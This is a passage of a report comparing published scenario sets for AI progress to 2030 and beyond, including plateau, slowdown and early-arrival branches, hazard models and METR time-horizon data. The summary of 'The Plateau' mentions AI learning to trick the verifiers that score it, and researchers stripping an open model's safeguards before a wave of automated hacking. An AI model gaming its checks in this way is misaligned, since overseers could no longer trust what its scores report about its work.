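| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
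| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The capability column has only three values, one for each trajectory. AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks in the first trajectory, matches most people at most cognitive tasks in the second, and outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks in the third. The first two trajectories have two scenarios each and the third has one.

The pairs show how much outcomes can vary at the same level of AI capability. In both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks and unemployment is stable, while in Transformation Economy, companies replace many of their staff and unemployment rises to recession levels. A set with one story per arrival date could include only one of these outcomes, and readers might think that level of AI makes it inevitable.

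The office considers the likelihood of each scenario outside the report's scope. The experts voted for diversity and usefulness, not likelihood, so the shares of stories depicting a slowdown (40%), continued progress (40%) and a take-off (20%) aren't probabilities. Scenarios for a fixed year can still include probabilities. A workshop run by the forecasting platform Metaculus with the policy team of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, combined four possible states of the world in 2030 with probabilistic forecasts from subject experts and professional forecasters.

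### A slowdown but no plateau

The lowest capability score in the UK set still means AI "substantially more capable" than 2026 systems. In both scenarios with that score, progress slows only after 2028, and by 2030 AI writes nearly all code and matches a competent human assistant on well-defined tasks. One of the report's key findings is that AI capabilities will continue to increase.

The three UK trajectories closely resemble the OECD's top three branches. AI completes tasks lasting days in the lowest trajectory and a month or more in the middle one, much as in Progress Slows and Progress Continues. The UK report cites the OECD paper and lists Hobbs among its outside contributors. But the UK report has no equivalent of Progress Stalls, so a department that wanted to test its plans against several years without better AI would have to write that scenario itself.

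The office had some reason to set a higher floor. Its report puts METR's figure for software tasks at 12 hours by February 2026, well above the OECD's plateau of about four hours. That is an argument against a plateau at the 2025 level, but it doesn't rule out a higher one starting in 2027.

The floor can also go out of date because it is relative to the AI of mid-2026. In Slow Burn, AI in 2030 is still limited at producing novel insights, but the Millennium-level mathematical result that Todd credits to AI came only three months after the report.

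### What readers can and cannot see

A fixed-year set describes the world before transformative AI arrives, which a set of arrival dates may skip. A story in which it arrives in 2038 might include very little about 2030, although a ministry planning its recruitment for that year needs to know whether AI will be doing the work of junior staff. Every branch of the OECD and UK sets covers this. A fixed year also makes a stall easy to depict, because the builder only has to describe AI that has stopped improving, not decide whether the stall ends in 2035 or lasts forever.

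Readers of a set that describes one fixed year mainly lose the path AI took to get there. Hobbs and colleagues point out that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then reach a plateau. Under their rules, software capability that followed the current trend until mid-2028 and then stopped would be at the same level in mid-2030 as in the Progress Slows scenario. But AI would still be improving in Progress Slows, while in the other world it would have been stuck for two years. A government would want to know which world it was in before it approved a decade of spending on data centres.

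The UK narratives still include some arrival dates. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, so the scenario is in effect a short-timeline branch with a date. In Transformation Economy, AI can do most remote work, also from 2029. The other three stories describe what AI can do "by 2030" but don't include the dates when it gained those abilities.

The Government Office for Science also adds an "Outlook to 2040" to each scenario, which covers some of the arrivals that fall after the fixed year. In the outlook for Slow Burn, transformative AI seems to require new architectures, which developers may eventually find. Institutions might by then have had more time to prepare, or a sudden breakthrough might catch them off guard. In the Open Frontier outlook, transformative AI could arrive within the decade. In Transformation Economy, fully automating AI research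 could suddenly produce systems that vastly outperform experts.

These outlooks are short, and none includes the probability of a later arrival. Slow Burn is compatible with either a 60% or a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2040, and the two would call for very different plans. If the office published this probability for each scenario, readers could keep the detailed picture of 2030 and still learn something about the years after it.

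## Is late arrival the same branch as a lasting plateau?

A story in which AI progress slows before 2030, like the UK's Slow Burn, can continue in at least four ways:

- Slow progress: AI keeps improving at a lower rate until it becomes transformative.
- A pause: progress stops for some years, and then a breakthrough restarts it.
- A method ceiling: current methods reach a limit that more computing power and data cannot overcome, so transformative AI has to wait for a different method.
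- A lasting ceiling: nobody ever finds a method that gets past the limit.

AI progress may pause for reasons unrelated to the methods. In Open Frontier, another scenario from the Government Office for Science, progress slows because a geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply of chips, and it could pick up again once supplies recover. Under a method ceiling, AI fails to improve even if chips are plentiful. A scenario set with a single branch for slow or late AI groups all four cases together, even though transformative AI never arrives under a lasting ceiling.

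### A yearly chance of arrival

A simple model shows what a set loses by merging them. The hazard is the chance that transformative AI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived already. The chance of still waiting after n years is

(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ),

where h₁ is the hazard in the first year, h₂ the hazard in the second, and so on. The probability of "never" is the value this product approaches as n grows without limit.

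Suppose the hazard stays at zero under a lasting ceiling and is 1% a year from 2027 to 2036 in the other three cases. From 2037, the hazard rises to 5% under slow progress, as AI nears the threshold, and to 20% after the breakthrough that ends the pause. Under the method ceiling, it rises to only 2%, the yearly chance that researchers find a new method that works.

| Case | Hazard from 2037 | Arrival by 2036 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Never |
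|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 5% | 10% | 56% | 97% | 0% |
| Pause | 20% | 10% | 96% | Over 99.9% | 0% |
| Method ceiling | 2% | 10% | 32% | 75% | 0% |
| Lasting ceiling | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The numbers are invented, but the zeros in the last column don't depend on them. If the hazard stays above some fixed positive level, however low, the chance of "never" is zero. That chance stays above zero only if the hazard shrinks fast enough for its yearly values to add up to a finite total. For example, a hazard that starts at 5% and falls by a tenth every year adds up to 50%, which leaves about a 60% chance of "never".

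The distinction between late arrival and a lasting plateau can be too fine for practical use. If transformative AI had a constant 0.1% chance of arriving each year, it would be certain to arrive eventually, but the median wait would be almost 700 years. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a 20% chance of no agreed AGI before 2100. That 20% could be any mixture of late arrival and "never".

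Waiting does little to distinguish the four cases. Someone who gave each a 25% probability in 2026, and had seen no transformative AI by the end of 2036, would raise the probability of a lasting ceiling only to 27%, because all four cases predict ten years without an arrival.

Measures of capability are more useful because they keep rising under slow progress and go flat in the other three cases. But a flat line looks the same whether it will last five years or forever. To tell which, an observer would need to know why progress had stopped, and researchers could easily disagree about that for a decade.

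### Why progress might slow around 2030

Most of the case for a slowdown around 2030 rests on how fast the inputs to AI have been growing. Hobbs and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading models has more than quadrupled every year since 2010. Its cost has grown by a factor of 2.8 a year, and the electricity it needs by a factor of 2.3. If the trend held until 2030, a developer could train a model with 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Training it would need about 6 gigawatts, compared with about 20 for all the data centres in the United States when the estimate was made.

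The estimates in the OECD paper put the limit on electricity first, around 2030, and the limits on chip production and data at about the same time or slightly later. Training sets have been growing faster than the web, which supplies much of their text. Progress also depends on investors, who may stop paying if the returns disappoint. One source of progress, training models to reason, was due to slow even sooner. Developers had been increasing the computing power for it about tenfold a year, which they could keep up only until it took all their computing power for training, perhaps in 2026.

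The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, says progress in algorithms and system design could also stall. It notes that scaling laws, the regular gains in performance from larger models, are observations and not laws of nature.

Some forecasters infer from such limits that transformative AI will arrive either by about 2030 or much later. In the hazard model, this means the yearly chance of arrival is high while the inputs grow quickly and low afterwards. If the hazard is 10% a year through 2030 and 2% after that, the probability of arrival is 7.3% in 2030 but only 1.3% in 2031, and the median arrival year is 2044. If the slowdown only halves the hazard, to 5%, the median is 2036, so the inference to "much later" requires a severe slowdown.

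Scarce inputs are also a much better argument for slow progress than for a ceiling. If spending on training stopped growing, cheaper hardware would still provide about 30% more computing power each year. Progress would continue, but developers would need just over five years to get the fourfold increase they used to get in one.

A ceiling instead requires that additional computing power and data no longer produce better AI. Hobbs and colleagues had mixed evidence for this. People who worked on GPT-4.5, a very large OpenAI model released in early 2025, suggested that its size had brought smaller gains than before, and users didn't prefer it to a cheaper model. Yet it did substantially better on a range of tests. Hobbs and colleagues also give reasons to doubt their own stall scenario. Past trends make some useful new algorithms likely by 2030, and AI would still improve even if the gains from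 scale were disappointing. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, accounted for more than 10% of the gains in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but progress in those years came from many innovations together. For a complete stall, most of those sources of progress would have to stop producing gains at once.

### How long a delay slower computing growth would cause

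*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the delay. It measures progress by METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time.

In their model, the time horizon depends on the computing power used in training, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which need computing power too, and new ideas may get harder to find. When computing power grows more slowly, developers therefore lose twice, through smaller training runs and through fewer experiments. After a short adjustment the result is

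growth of time horizon = c × growth of computing power,

where c is a constant that Whitfill and colleagues estimate from OpenAI's record between 2018 and 2025. Halving the growth of computing power halves the growth of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues checked one prediction of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share the same algorithms but differ in computing power. On a logarithmic scale, the relationship was close to the straight line the model predicts, with some levelling off among the largest models. They don't consider this result decisive.

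They then applied the formula to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which computing power grows at about the old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under these forecasts, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that completes them 80% of the time is delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress they require happens after the slowdown.

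Delays of four and seven years belong in a slowdown branch because the equations don't contain a ceiling. Even if computing power stopped growing, the algorithms would keep improving, by a smaller percentage each year.

Results from 2026 suggest that the delay for month-long tasks could be shorter still. In February 2026, AI's time horizon was 12 hours, which is fewer than four doublings short of a month if a month is 167 working hours. At the old pace of seven months per doubling, it would reach a month in spring 2028, about when OpenAI's slowdown is due to begin.

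The model also assumes that computing power sets the pace of research, not the number or skill of researchers. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI rapidly improves AI without more hardware. Whitfill and colleagues call the assumption contestable, and it now looks weaker. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR estimated that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and had observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

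Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The finding also comes from a company whose computing power was growing, so it can't establish how far AI researchers would get without more hardware. It does make arrival before 2030 more likely. The "much later" half of the inference still depends on a severe slowdown or a method ceiling, and slower growth in computing power alone does not establish either.

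### "The Plateau" and its two endings

Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) narrate a stall year by year in "The Plateau", one of five scenarios in *Advanced AI*, which they wrote for the Centre for Future Generations. Each scenario has two endings.

Developers first run out of high-quality data, then turn to training by trial and error, in which a program called a verifier checks whether the AI has solved a task. Each field needs its own verifier, and the AI often learns to trick the verifier instead of mastering the task. Meanwhile, a trade war and the threat of recession put off investors. By late 2026, companies can no longer afford ever-larger models and compete on smaller ones that run on phones and laptops. In early 2027, the leading company, FrontierAI, bets on one last training run with five times the computing power of any public model.

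In the ending "A bright winter", the run brings only modest gains. AI stocks crash and many start-ups fold, but assistants and research tools keep tens of millions of users. The slower pace gives most people time to adapt, and by 2029 AI is an ordinary tool.

In "Decentralised mayhem", the run succeeds. Four months later a rival releases a similar model that anyone can download, and by December 2027 a group of researchers has removed its safeguards. A wave of automated hacking follows, and governments ban the open publication of models above a certain size.

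"A bright winter" and "Decentralised mayhem" share a scenario title, but only "A bright winter" is a plateau, while "Decentralised mayhem" is a pause followed by a breakthrough. Their events are identical until the last training run finishes, so nobody in early 2027 could tell which one they were in. Because "A bright winter" stops in 2029, its readers can't tell whether the ceiling is a limit of the method or a lasting one.

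The story already differs from what has happened. In the story, capabilities have levelled off and investment has dried up by late 2026, whereas in reality METR was finding that progress at Anthropic had sped up.

### Preparing for a wait or for a ceiling

Late arrival and a lasting plateau call for much the same policies on existing AI. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* warns that wider use of current systems is enough to change work and cultural institutions, so no scenario offers business as usual. Governments would have to deal with AI-assisted hacking and fraud in either case.

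The policies differ in how much governments keep preparing for transformative AI. If governments knew a plateau would last, they could close the teams that test new models for dangerous abilities, write detailed rules for a technology that has stopped changing, and direct safety research at the faults of existing products. If transformative AI is only late, each of those decisions leaves them less prepared for it.

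In its outlook for Slow Burn, the Government Office for Science warns that slower progress could make institutions more likely to be "surprised" by a later breakthrough. The scenario contains some of the reasons. After a market correction in 2028, investment cuts hold back safety research, and developers concentrate on selling existing models while still looking for new designs, perhaps ones that rely less on scale. A government that watched for danger by tracking the largest training runs might miss such a breakthrough. Policymakers in "Decentralised mayhem" fail in a similar way, treating FrontierAI's success as an isolated event and largely overlooking its implications.

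Governments can justify paying for decades to watch for a breakthrough that may never come if the monitoring costs little compared with the losses that early warning would prevent. As a rough calculation, suppose a monitoring team costs £10 million a year, and a breakthrough has a 2% chance of happening in any year. The team is worth its cost if early warning would save more than £500 million. If the government also thinks it 50% likely that the plateau is permanent, the figure doubles to £1 billion. For a country facing the recession-level unemployment of the UK's Transformation Economy scenario, early warning could easily save that much, provided that it led to action. By the same calculation, a programme costing £5 billion a year is much harder to justify. The prospect of a long wait is therefore a reason to prefer small, permanent precautions that governments can expand quickly.

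The UK report suggests that slower progress would give China more time to overtake the United States, and that this could have enormous consequences if transformative AI then arrived. If AI progress instead hit a lasting ceiling, the change in leadership would matter much less.

### How a plateau "at today's level" went out of date

In the OECD's Progress Stalls scenario, AI levels off at double the task length of 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 2 hours 17 minutes, which confirms the starting figure of 137 minutes, so the 217 minutes in the OECD's text is a mistake. Doubling 137 minutes gives a plateau of 274 minutes, or about 4.6 hours, which the OECD rounds down to 4.

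AI had probably passed that level before the paper came out in February 2026. METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart in December 2025, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the model's time horizon at about five hours.

| Model or scenario | METR added it | Software tasks completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| OECD plateau for 2030 | – | 4.6 hours |
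| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |

Five hours is too close to the OECD's 4.6-hour plateau to prove much, but the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, entirely above the plateau. The mistaken figure of 217 minutes would have put the plateau at 7.2 hours, still well below the central estimate for Opus 4.6.

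The width of that interval shows how close the test was to its limit. METR had few very long tasks, and the newest models could do most of the tasks it set them. METR (2026) explained in March that the results had become more sensitive to choices in the analysis, and that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent figures by up to 20%. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When a test runs out of hard tasks, its results can level off while AI is still improving, and a reader could easily mistake that for a plateau.

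METR's latest update includes much longer tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues write that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The models did worse on the new tests that depend on judgment. They designed new evaluations at METR's request, but its staff found none of them useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

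### What a single measure can show

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks AI can do, not how long it can work by itself. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. A 12-hour horizon means AI has about an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled newcomer to the project 12 hours. An employee who already knows the code and the colleagues might finish it much sooner.

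Equal multiples of task length aren't equal amounts of progress either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

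The UK report shows the time horizon rising from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, or one doubling every three months. Nearly three of those seven and a half doublings were in the easy stretch below 30 minutes. The rise from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 was entirely above 30 minutes, so Fithian's finding gives no reason to discount the passing of the OECD's plateau.

Models that do well on tests may also fall short in ordinary jobs. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

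Much of the recent progress fits AI as a Narrow Tool, a variation of Progress Stalls in which problem solving can improve in coding and mathematics while the scenario's other eight abilities stay where they were. But the variation also assumes that AI can't link tasks together to pursue larger goals over longer periods, and success on 12-hour tasks counts against that.

Scenario builders can keep a plateau branch usable for longer by defining it with a start date and a limit on growth. No result published before the end of 2027 could contradict "no more than one doubling of task length after the end of 2027", whereas "double the level of 2025" was out of date within months. The limit should cover several abilities, because otherwise improvement in coding alone would end the plateau.

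## Which timeline branches have published sets included since 2015?

Five of seven independent scenario sets made between 2023 and 2026 have no plateau branch. All seven depict fast progress and six depict a slowdown or a plateau, but none includes a scenario in which transformative AI arrives after 2035. The sample is not exhaustive, and the count of five depends on two borderline classifications.

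### Rules for inclusion and coding

To qualify, a work must describe how AI might develop up to a stated year, in enough detail to tell whether the most capable systems are still improving by then. This excludes undated stories and forecasts that don't describe how events unfold. Works with only one branch appear in the table but don't count toward the shares, because they can't depict both an early arrival and a plateau.

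A branch can have one of five labels:

- Short: by the end of 2035, AI matches or surpasses human experts at most cognitive work, or transforms society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.
- Medium: AI does so between 2036 and 2050.
- Long: AI does so after 2050.
- Slowdown: the most capable systems are still improving in the last year described, but more slowly than when the authors wrote.
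- Plateau: the most capable systems have stopped improving, or nearly so, by the last year described.

The 2035 boundary comes from *Pathways to short TAI timelines*, a 2025 report by the research group Convergence Analysis, which defines a short timeline as arrival within ten years. Each branch is labelled by the events it describes, regardless of its title. A branch has no label if progress stays on trend but AI doesn't reach the threshold before the set ends, as in the OECD's Progress Continues.

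### Two works from before 2023

The Millennium Project, an international network of futurists, published three scenarios for 2050 in *Work/Technology 2050* (2019). The first extends existing trends, with uneven adoption of new technology and high unemployment in countries that failed to plan. The other two involve artificial general intelligence. In one, governments fail to anticipate its effects, and unemployment soars in the 2030s. In the other, they prepare for it and phase in a universal basic income. The scenarios differ mainly in how well governments respond, and AI doesn't stop improving in any of them.

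Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021) tells a single year-by-year story of the approach to transformative AI, stopping in 2026 before it arrives.

Two works are too few to show what scenario builders generally did between 2015 and 2022, so the shares start in 2023.

### Twelve works compared

The first British set is *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) by the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which made the scenarios for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 but published them only in April 2025. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) is the full paper on the four job-market scenarios for 2030. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the evidence on AI risks. The table also includes the three scenarios that Murphy and colleagues gave to the Forecasting Research Institute's expert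 panel, and *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner.

| Work | Year made | Last year described | Stories | Arrival | Slowdown or plateau | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millennium Project | 2019 | 2050 | 3 | Short or medium (2030s) | Neither | No |
| Kokotajlo | 2021 | 2026 | 1 | None by 2026 | Neither | No |
| GO-Science, first set | 2023 | 2030 | 5 | Short | Slowdown | No |
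| Aschenbrenner | 2024 | About 2030 | 1 | Short | Neither | No |
| *Pathways to short TAI timelines* | 2025 | 2035 | 7 | Short | Neither | No |
| *AI 2027* | 2025 | 2027, with later endings | 1 | Short | Neither | No |
| Centre for Future Generations | 2025 | 2029 to 2032 | 5 | Short | Plateau | No |
| Murphy and colleagues | 2025 | 2030 | 3 | Short | Slowdown | Forecast votes |
| World Economic Forum | 2026 | 2030 | 4 | Short (borderline) | Slowdown | No |
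| Hobbs and colleagues (OECD) | 2026 | 2030 | 4 | Short | Both | No |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2026 | 2030 | 4 | Short | Both | No |
| Government Office for Science, second set | 2026 | 2030 | 5 | Short | Slowdown | No |

Other works would qualify, such as the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* and the four scenarios for 2030 by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute (FLI).

Seven sets remain after excluding the single stories, the Millennium Project's set and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which reuses the OECD's branches. Five of the seven have no plateau by the strict rule. Only one, *Pathways to short TAI timelines*, has neither a plateau nor a slowdown.

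Plateaus are even rarer when counted by story rather than by set. The seven sets contain 33 stories, of which seven are slowdowns and two are plateaus. One of those two, the Centre for Future Generations' "The Plateau", has a plateau in only one of its two endings.

Many of the 33 stories differ in something other than AI progress. The World Economic Forum's four stories cover only two speeds of progress, and the five in the second British set cover only three levels of capability. The OECD gives each of its four stories a different level, and its set is the only one of the seven with both a slowdown and a plateau. Murphy and colleagues also give each story a different level, but they have only three stories and leave out the plateau.

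### Titles that suggest a stall

In the World Economic Forum's Stalled Progress scenario, AI "continues to improve, but capability breakthroughs are rare and costly." Economic progress stalls because workers lack the skills to use AI well. Productivity growth is patchy, and businesses automate mainly to fill vacancies. AI also advances gradually in the Forum's Co-Pilot Economy scenario, but workers have the skills to use it, and labour productivity grows faster than in the early 2020s. A planner who used Stalled Progress to prepare for a plateau in AI capabilities would be testing a training shortage instead.

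The "Slowdown" ending of *AI 2027* is still a short-timeline branch, because the leading company pauses to make its AI safer and then builds systems that far surpass people.

### Two slowdowns that are nearly plateaus

AI Disappoints, from the first British set, is the closest of the slowdowns to a plateau. AI companies struggle with inaccurate systems and a shortage of good data. Investors pull out in 2025, causing a brief financial crisis, and many move on to fusion energy and quantum computing. By 2030, the best systems are "only just moving beyond advanced generative AI". But developers have made some advances since 2023, and some businesses use semi-autonomous agents, so it counts as a slowdown under the strict rule.

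In AI Disappoints, AI in 2030 still struggles with complex reasoning and other multi-step tasks. METR's 12-hour result of February 2026 shows that real systems have already passed that level, so the scenario could now come true only if AI got worse. The scenario's 2025 bust didn't happen either. Capital spending by the largest technology firms more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, according to the Government Office for Science.

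Slow Burn, from the office's second set, has a capability score of 1, the same as AI Disappoints, but the AI in Slow Burn outperforms experts in software engineering and cybersecurity. Scenarios labelled "slowdown" therefore differ widely in how capable their AI is, and a slowdown scenario in one set can have more capable AI than a steady-progress scenario in an older set.

The slowest scenario from Murphy and colleagues is also hard to classify. In it, by the end of 2030, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. It writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student, but almost all scientific breakthroughs still come from people. Household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes.

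Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that even this scenario requires a great deal of progress, and described it as AGI or close to it. That description overstates the abilities of AI that rarely has a workable new idea. Bouchard's stronger objection is that panellists had to pick from three scenarios, none of which described AI that had more or less stopped improving.

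Murphy replied that the panel was choosing the scenario that best matched reality, so a forecaster who expected a stall could choose the slowest one. Adding scenarios would also have made the survey longer and the answers worse. But forecasters who expect a stall and those who expect modest gains both choose the slowest scenario, so the results can't show how many panellists expected each.

Murphy also mentioned that some people thought AI had already reached the slowest scenario in 2025. Another participant in the exchange suggested defining that scenario as one where AI does not improve significantly on 2025, though perhaps it is used much more widely. This definition would avoid arguments about what AI can do today.

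Events since then have made the slowest scenario look easier to reach. METR's 12-hour result suggests that AI had roughly met the software part by early 2026, although METR's tasks are tidier than freelance work and the result doesn't cover the robots. The panel leaned towards slow progress on at least one question. Its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, but Todd already credits AI with one at that level.

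Counting both AI Disappoints and this slowest scenario as plateaus would reduce the number of sets without a plateau from five of the seven to three (43%). The share changes this much because the sample is small and many scenario builders describe slow progress loosely.

### Seven routes to early arrival

The seven stories in *Pathways to short TAI timelines* all end with transformative AI by 2035. They differ in how it gets there:

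- Straight Path: more computing power keeps producing better AI, and nothing else is necessary.
- Rising Tide: growth in computing power hits a serious obstacle, but AI earns enough money to pay for getting past it.
- New Spark: the same obstacle appears, and AI keeps progress going by doing AI research.
- New Engine: AI does so much of the research that progress speeds up in spite of the obstacle.
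- Dual Engine: computing power keeps paying off, and AI does research as well.
- Two further stories rely on a new approach to building AI.

In Rising Tide, New Spark and New Engine, progress starts to stall but picks up again before 2035. These scenarios show how developers might overcome a plateau, but not what the world would be like if one lasted. The report discusses sceptical arguments at length, including that ideas might get harder to find and that data or investment might run out, but it doesn't build scenarios around them because its subject is early arrival.

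*Pathways to short TAI timelines* favours no single route, but it treats the number of plausible routes as a reason to believe more strongly in early arrival. This works for a reader who had thought of only one route and learns of others. It doesn't work as a general rule, because the first five routes come from a decision tree and only one of them can happen. Their probabilities simply add up:

P(arrival by one of the five) = P(route 1) + P(route 2) + … + P(route 5).

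Suppose someone gives the five stories a total probability of 40%. Splitting Straight Path into one version with cheap electricity and one with expensive electricity would make six stories, but the total would still be 40%. The number of short-timeline stories in a set therefore doesn't show how likely its builders think early arrival is.

### How early the short branches are

Several sets depict highly capable AI arriving by 2030. In the Centre for Future Generations' "Take-off", a company releases a system in November 2028 that could replace nearly every remote knowledge worker, and by 2030 AI runs entire organisations. In the second British set, AI outperforms experts from 2029. The OECD's "Progress Accelerates" and the fastest scenario from Murphy and colleagues both describe 2030. In Murphy and colleagues' scenario, AI outcompetes every human software engineer and does years of research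 in days or weeks.

Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, one of the two most advanced scenarios in the first British set, depicts a system that may amount to AGI by 2030. Some of the experts GO-Science consulted thought this implausible, while others thought it plausible enough to be worth planning for.

The World Economic Forum's fast scenarios are borderline cases of short timelines because AGI hasn't arrived by 2030. In Supercharged Progress, AI has "drastically" shortened the wait for AGI. But many occupations have disappeared and the world economy is growing at nearly 10% a year, which is close enough to an industrial revolution to call the scenario short. If the scenario didn't count, six of the seven sets would still have a short branch.

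### No arrivals after 2035

Five of the seven sets end in 2030. The Centre for Future Generations' last story runs to 2032, with an epilogue set in 2196, and *Pathways to short TAI timelines* stops at 2035. No set has a medium or long branch, although the curve fitted to Ord's percentiles puts 57% of the probability after 2036.

A few useful passages in the two British sets come close to describing the world in which AI finally arrives, but none does. The second set includes short outlooks to 2040. The first includes a remark that breakthroughs "could be on the horizon in the 2030s" after the disappointments of AI Disappoints, and a suggestion that ministers consider keeping the country's AI skills and infrastructure in the meantime.

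Slowdown branches don't fill the gap, because they describe 2030 in a world where transformative AI is late. A planner would learn very little from them about how a 2045 arrival would differ from a 2029 one.

The finding that medium and long branches are missing is firmer than the finding that plateaus are missing, because it rests on the last year each set describes, while the plateau count depends on two judgements about wording. Moving the cutoff for short timelines from 2035 to 2030 would affect only *Pathways to short TAI timelines*, which allows TAI to arrive at any time up to 2035.

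### One set of branches in two reports

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents the OECD's four branches under the same names and with the same historical precedents. It credits the OECD and explains that the two teams worked together to include them. Because both documents came out in February 2026 and include a plateau, a reader could easily think that two international bodies had independently judged a plateau plausible. Counting the two documents separately would lower the share of sets without a plateau from 71% to 63%.

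The safety report and the work by Hobbs and colleagues influenced each other. Hobbs and colleagues thank five members of the report's writing team for their input and list Bengio among the outside experts who contributed.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also gives evidence against some of the causes it lists for a stall. It estimates that the largest training runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts of electricity, and that American power projects can probably support runs of about 10 gigawatts. It also considers chip production unlikely to stop the growth of the largest models before 2030. The two main remaining causes of a plateau by 2030 would be investors losing interest and larger models no longer being much better.

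The other sets aren't fully independent either. Hobbs and Dexter Docherty, who wrote the OECD paper with four colleagues, also contributed to the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios, so both worked on the two sets that include a plateau. Hobbs also contributed to the second British set. The Centre's other advisers included Kokotajlo, Lifland and a researcher from Convergence Analysis. This overlap doesn't mean that anyone copied a branch, and the Centre notes that its advisers don't necessarily endorse the result. But it makes the seven sets weaker evidence of what scenario builders in general consider worth depicting than seven independent sets would be.

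### Percentages that were not probabilities

Murphy and colleagues produced the only numbers attached to whole branches in the seven sets. The survey asked experts what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the state of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reported the average answers, 28% for the slowest scenario and 23% for the fastest, as the chances experts gave the scenarios themselves.

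Bouchard compared this to an election, where a candidate forecast to get 55% of the vote might have a 90% chance of winning.

An example with two imaginary panellists shows how much information is missing. The first thinks there is a 25% chance of progress so fast that everyone on the panel will choose the fastest scenario, and a 75% chance that nobody will. The second is certain that AI in 2030 will be hard to classify and that a quarter of the panel will choose the fastest scenario. Both expect, on average, that 25% of the panel will choose it, but only the first thinks the choice could be unanimous.

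On the form, the first panellist could enter either 25%, the average of the possible results, or 0%, the most likely single result. Entering 0% would appear to rule out the fastest scenario. An expected vote share equals a probability only if the panel is sure to be unanimous and everyone reports an average.

Murphy defended the method because it lets the institute reward accurate answers. Nobody can measure directly whether progress was "slow", but the institute can count the panel's opinions in 2030. The institute nevertheless changed its wording in December 2025, and the report now gives the 23% as the share of panellists expected to choose the fastest scenario. A planner who had been using the 28% and the 23% as branch weights would need new ones.

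Metaculus and FLI also attached forecasts to their scenarios. About 20 people took part in their workshop, but only five or six answered each question on average, so one participant changing their mind could noticeably shift the median. The two organizations warned that the forecasts had "low to moderate resilience".

### Official bodies, research groups and individuals

The OECD and the British government produced three of the seven sets, and research groups produced another three. The World Economic Forum, an international organisation with many corporate members, made the seventh.

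| Producer | Sets | With a plateau | With a slowdown or plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official bodies | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Research groups | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| World Economic Forum | 1 | 0 | 1 |

One of the three sets from official bodies includes a plateau, as does one of the three from research groups. These counts are too small to show whether the two kinds of publisher really are alike. One more official set with a plateau would raise the official share from a third to a half. Even if all three research group sets had included a plateau and none of the official sets had, a split that complete, in either direction, would occur by chance one time in ten. The difference in the last column comes from a single report, *Pathways to short TAI timelines*, which set out to cover only early arrival.

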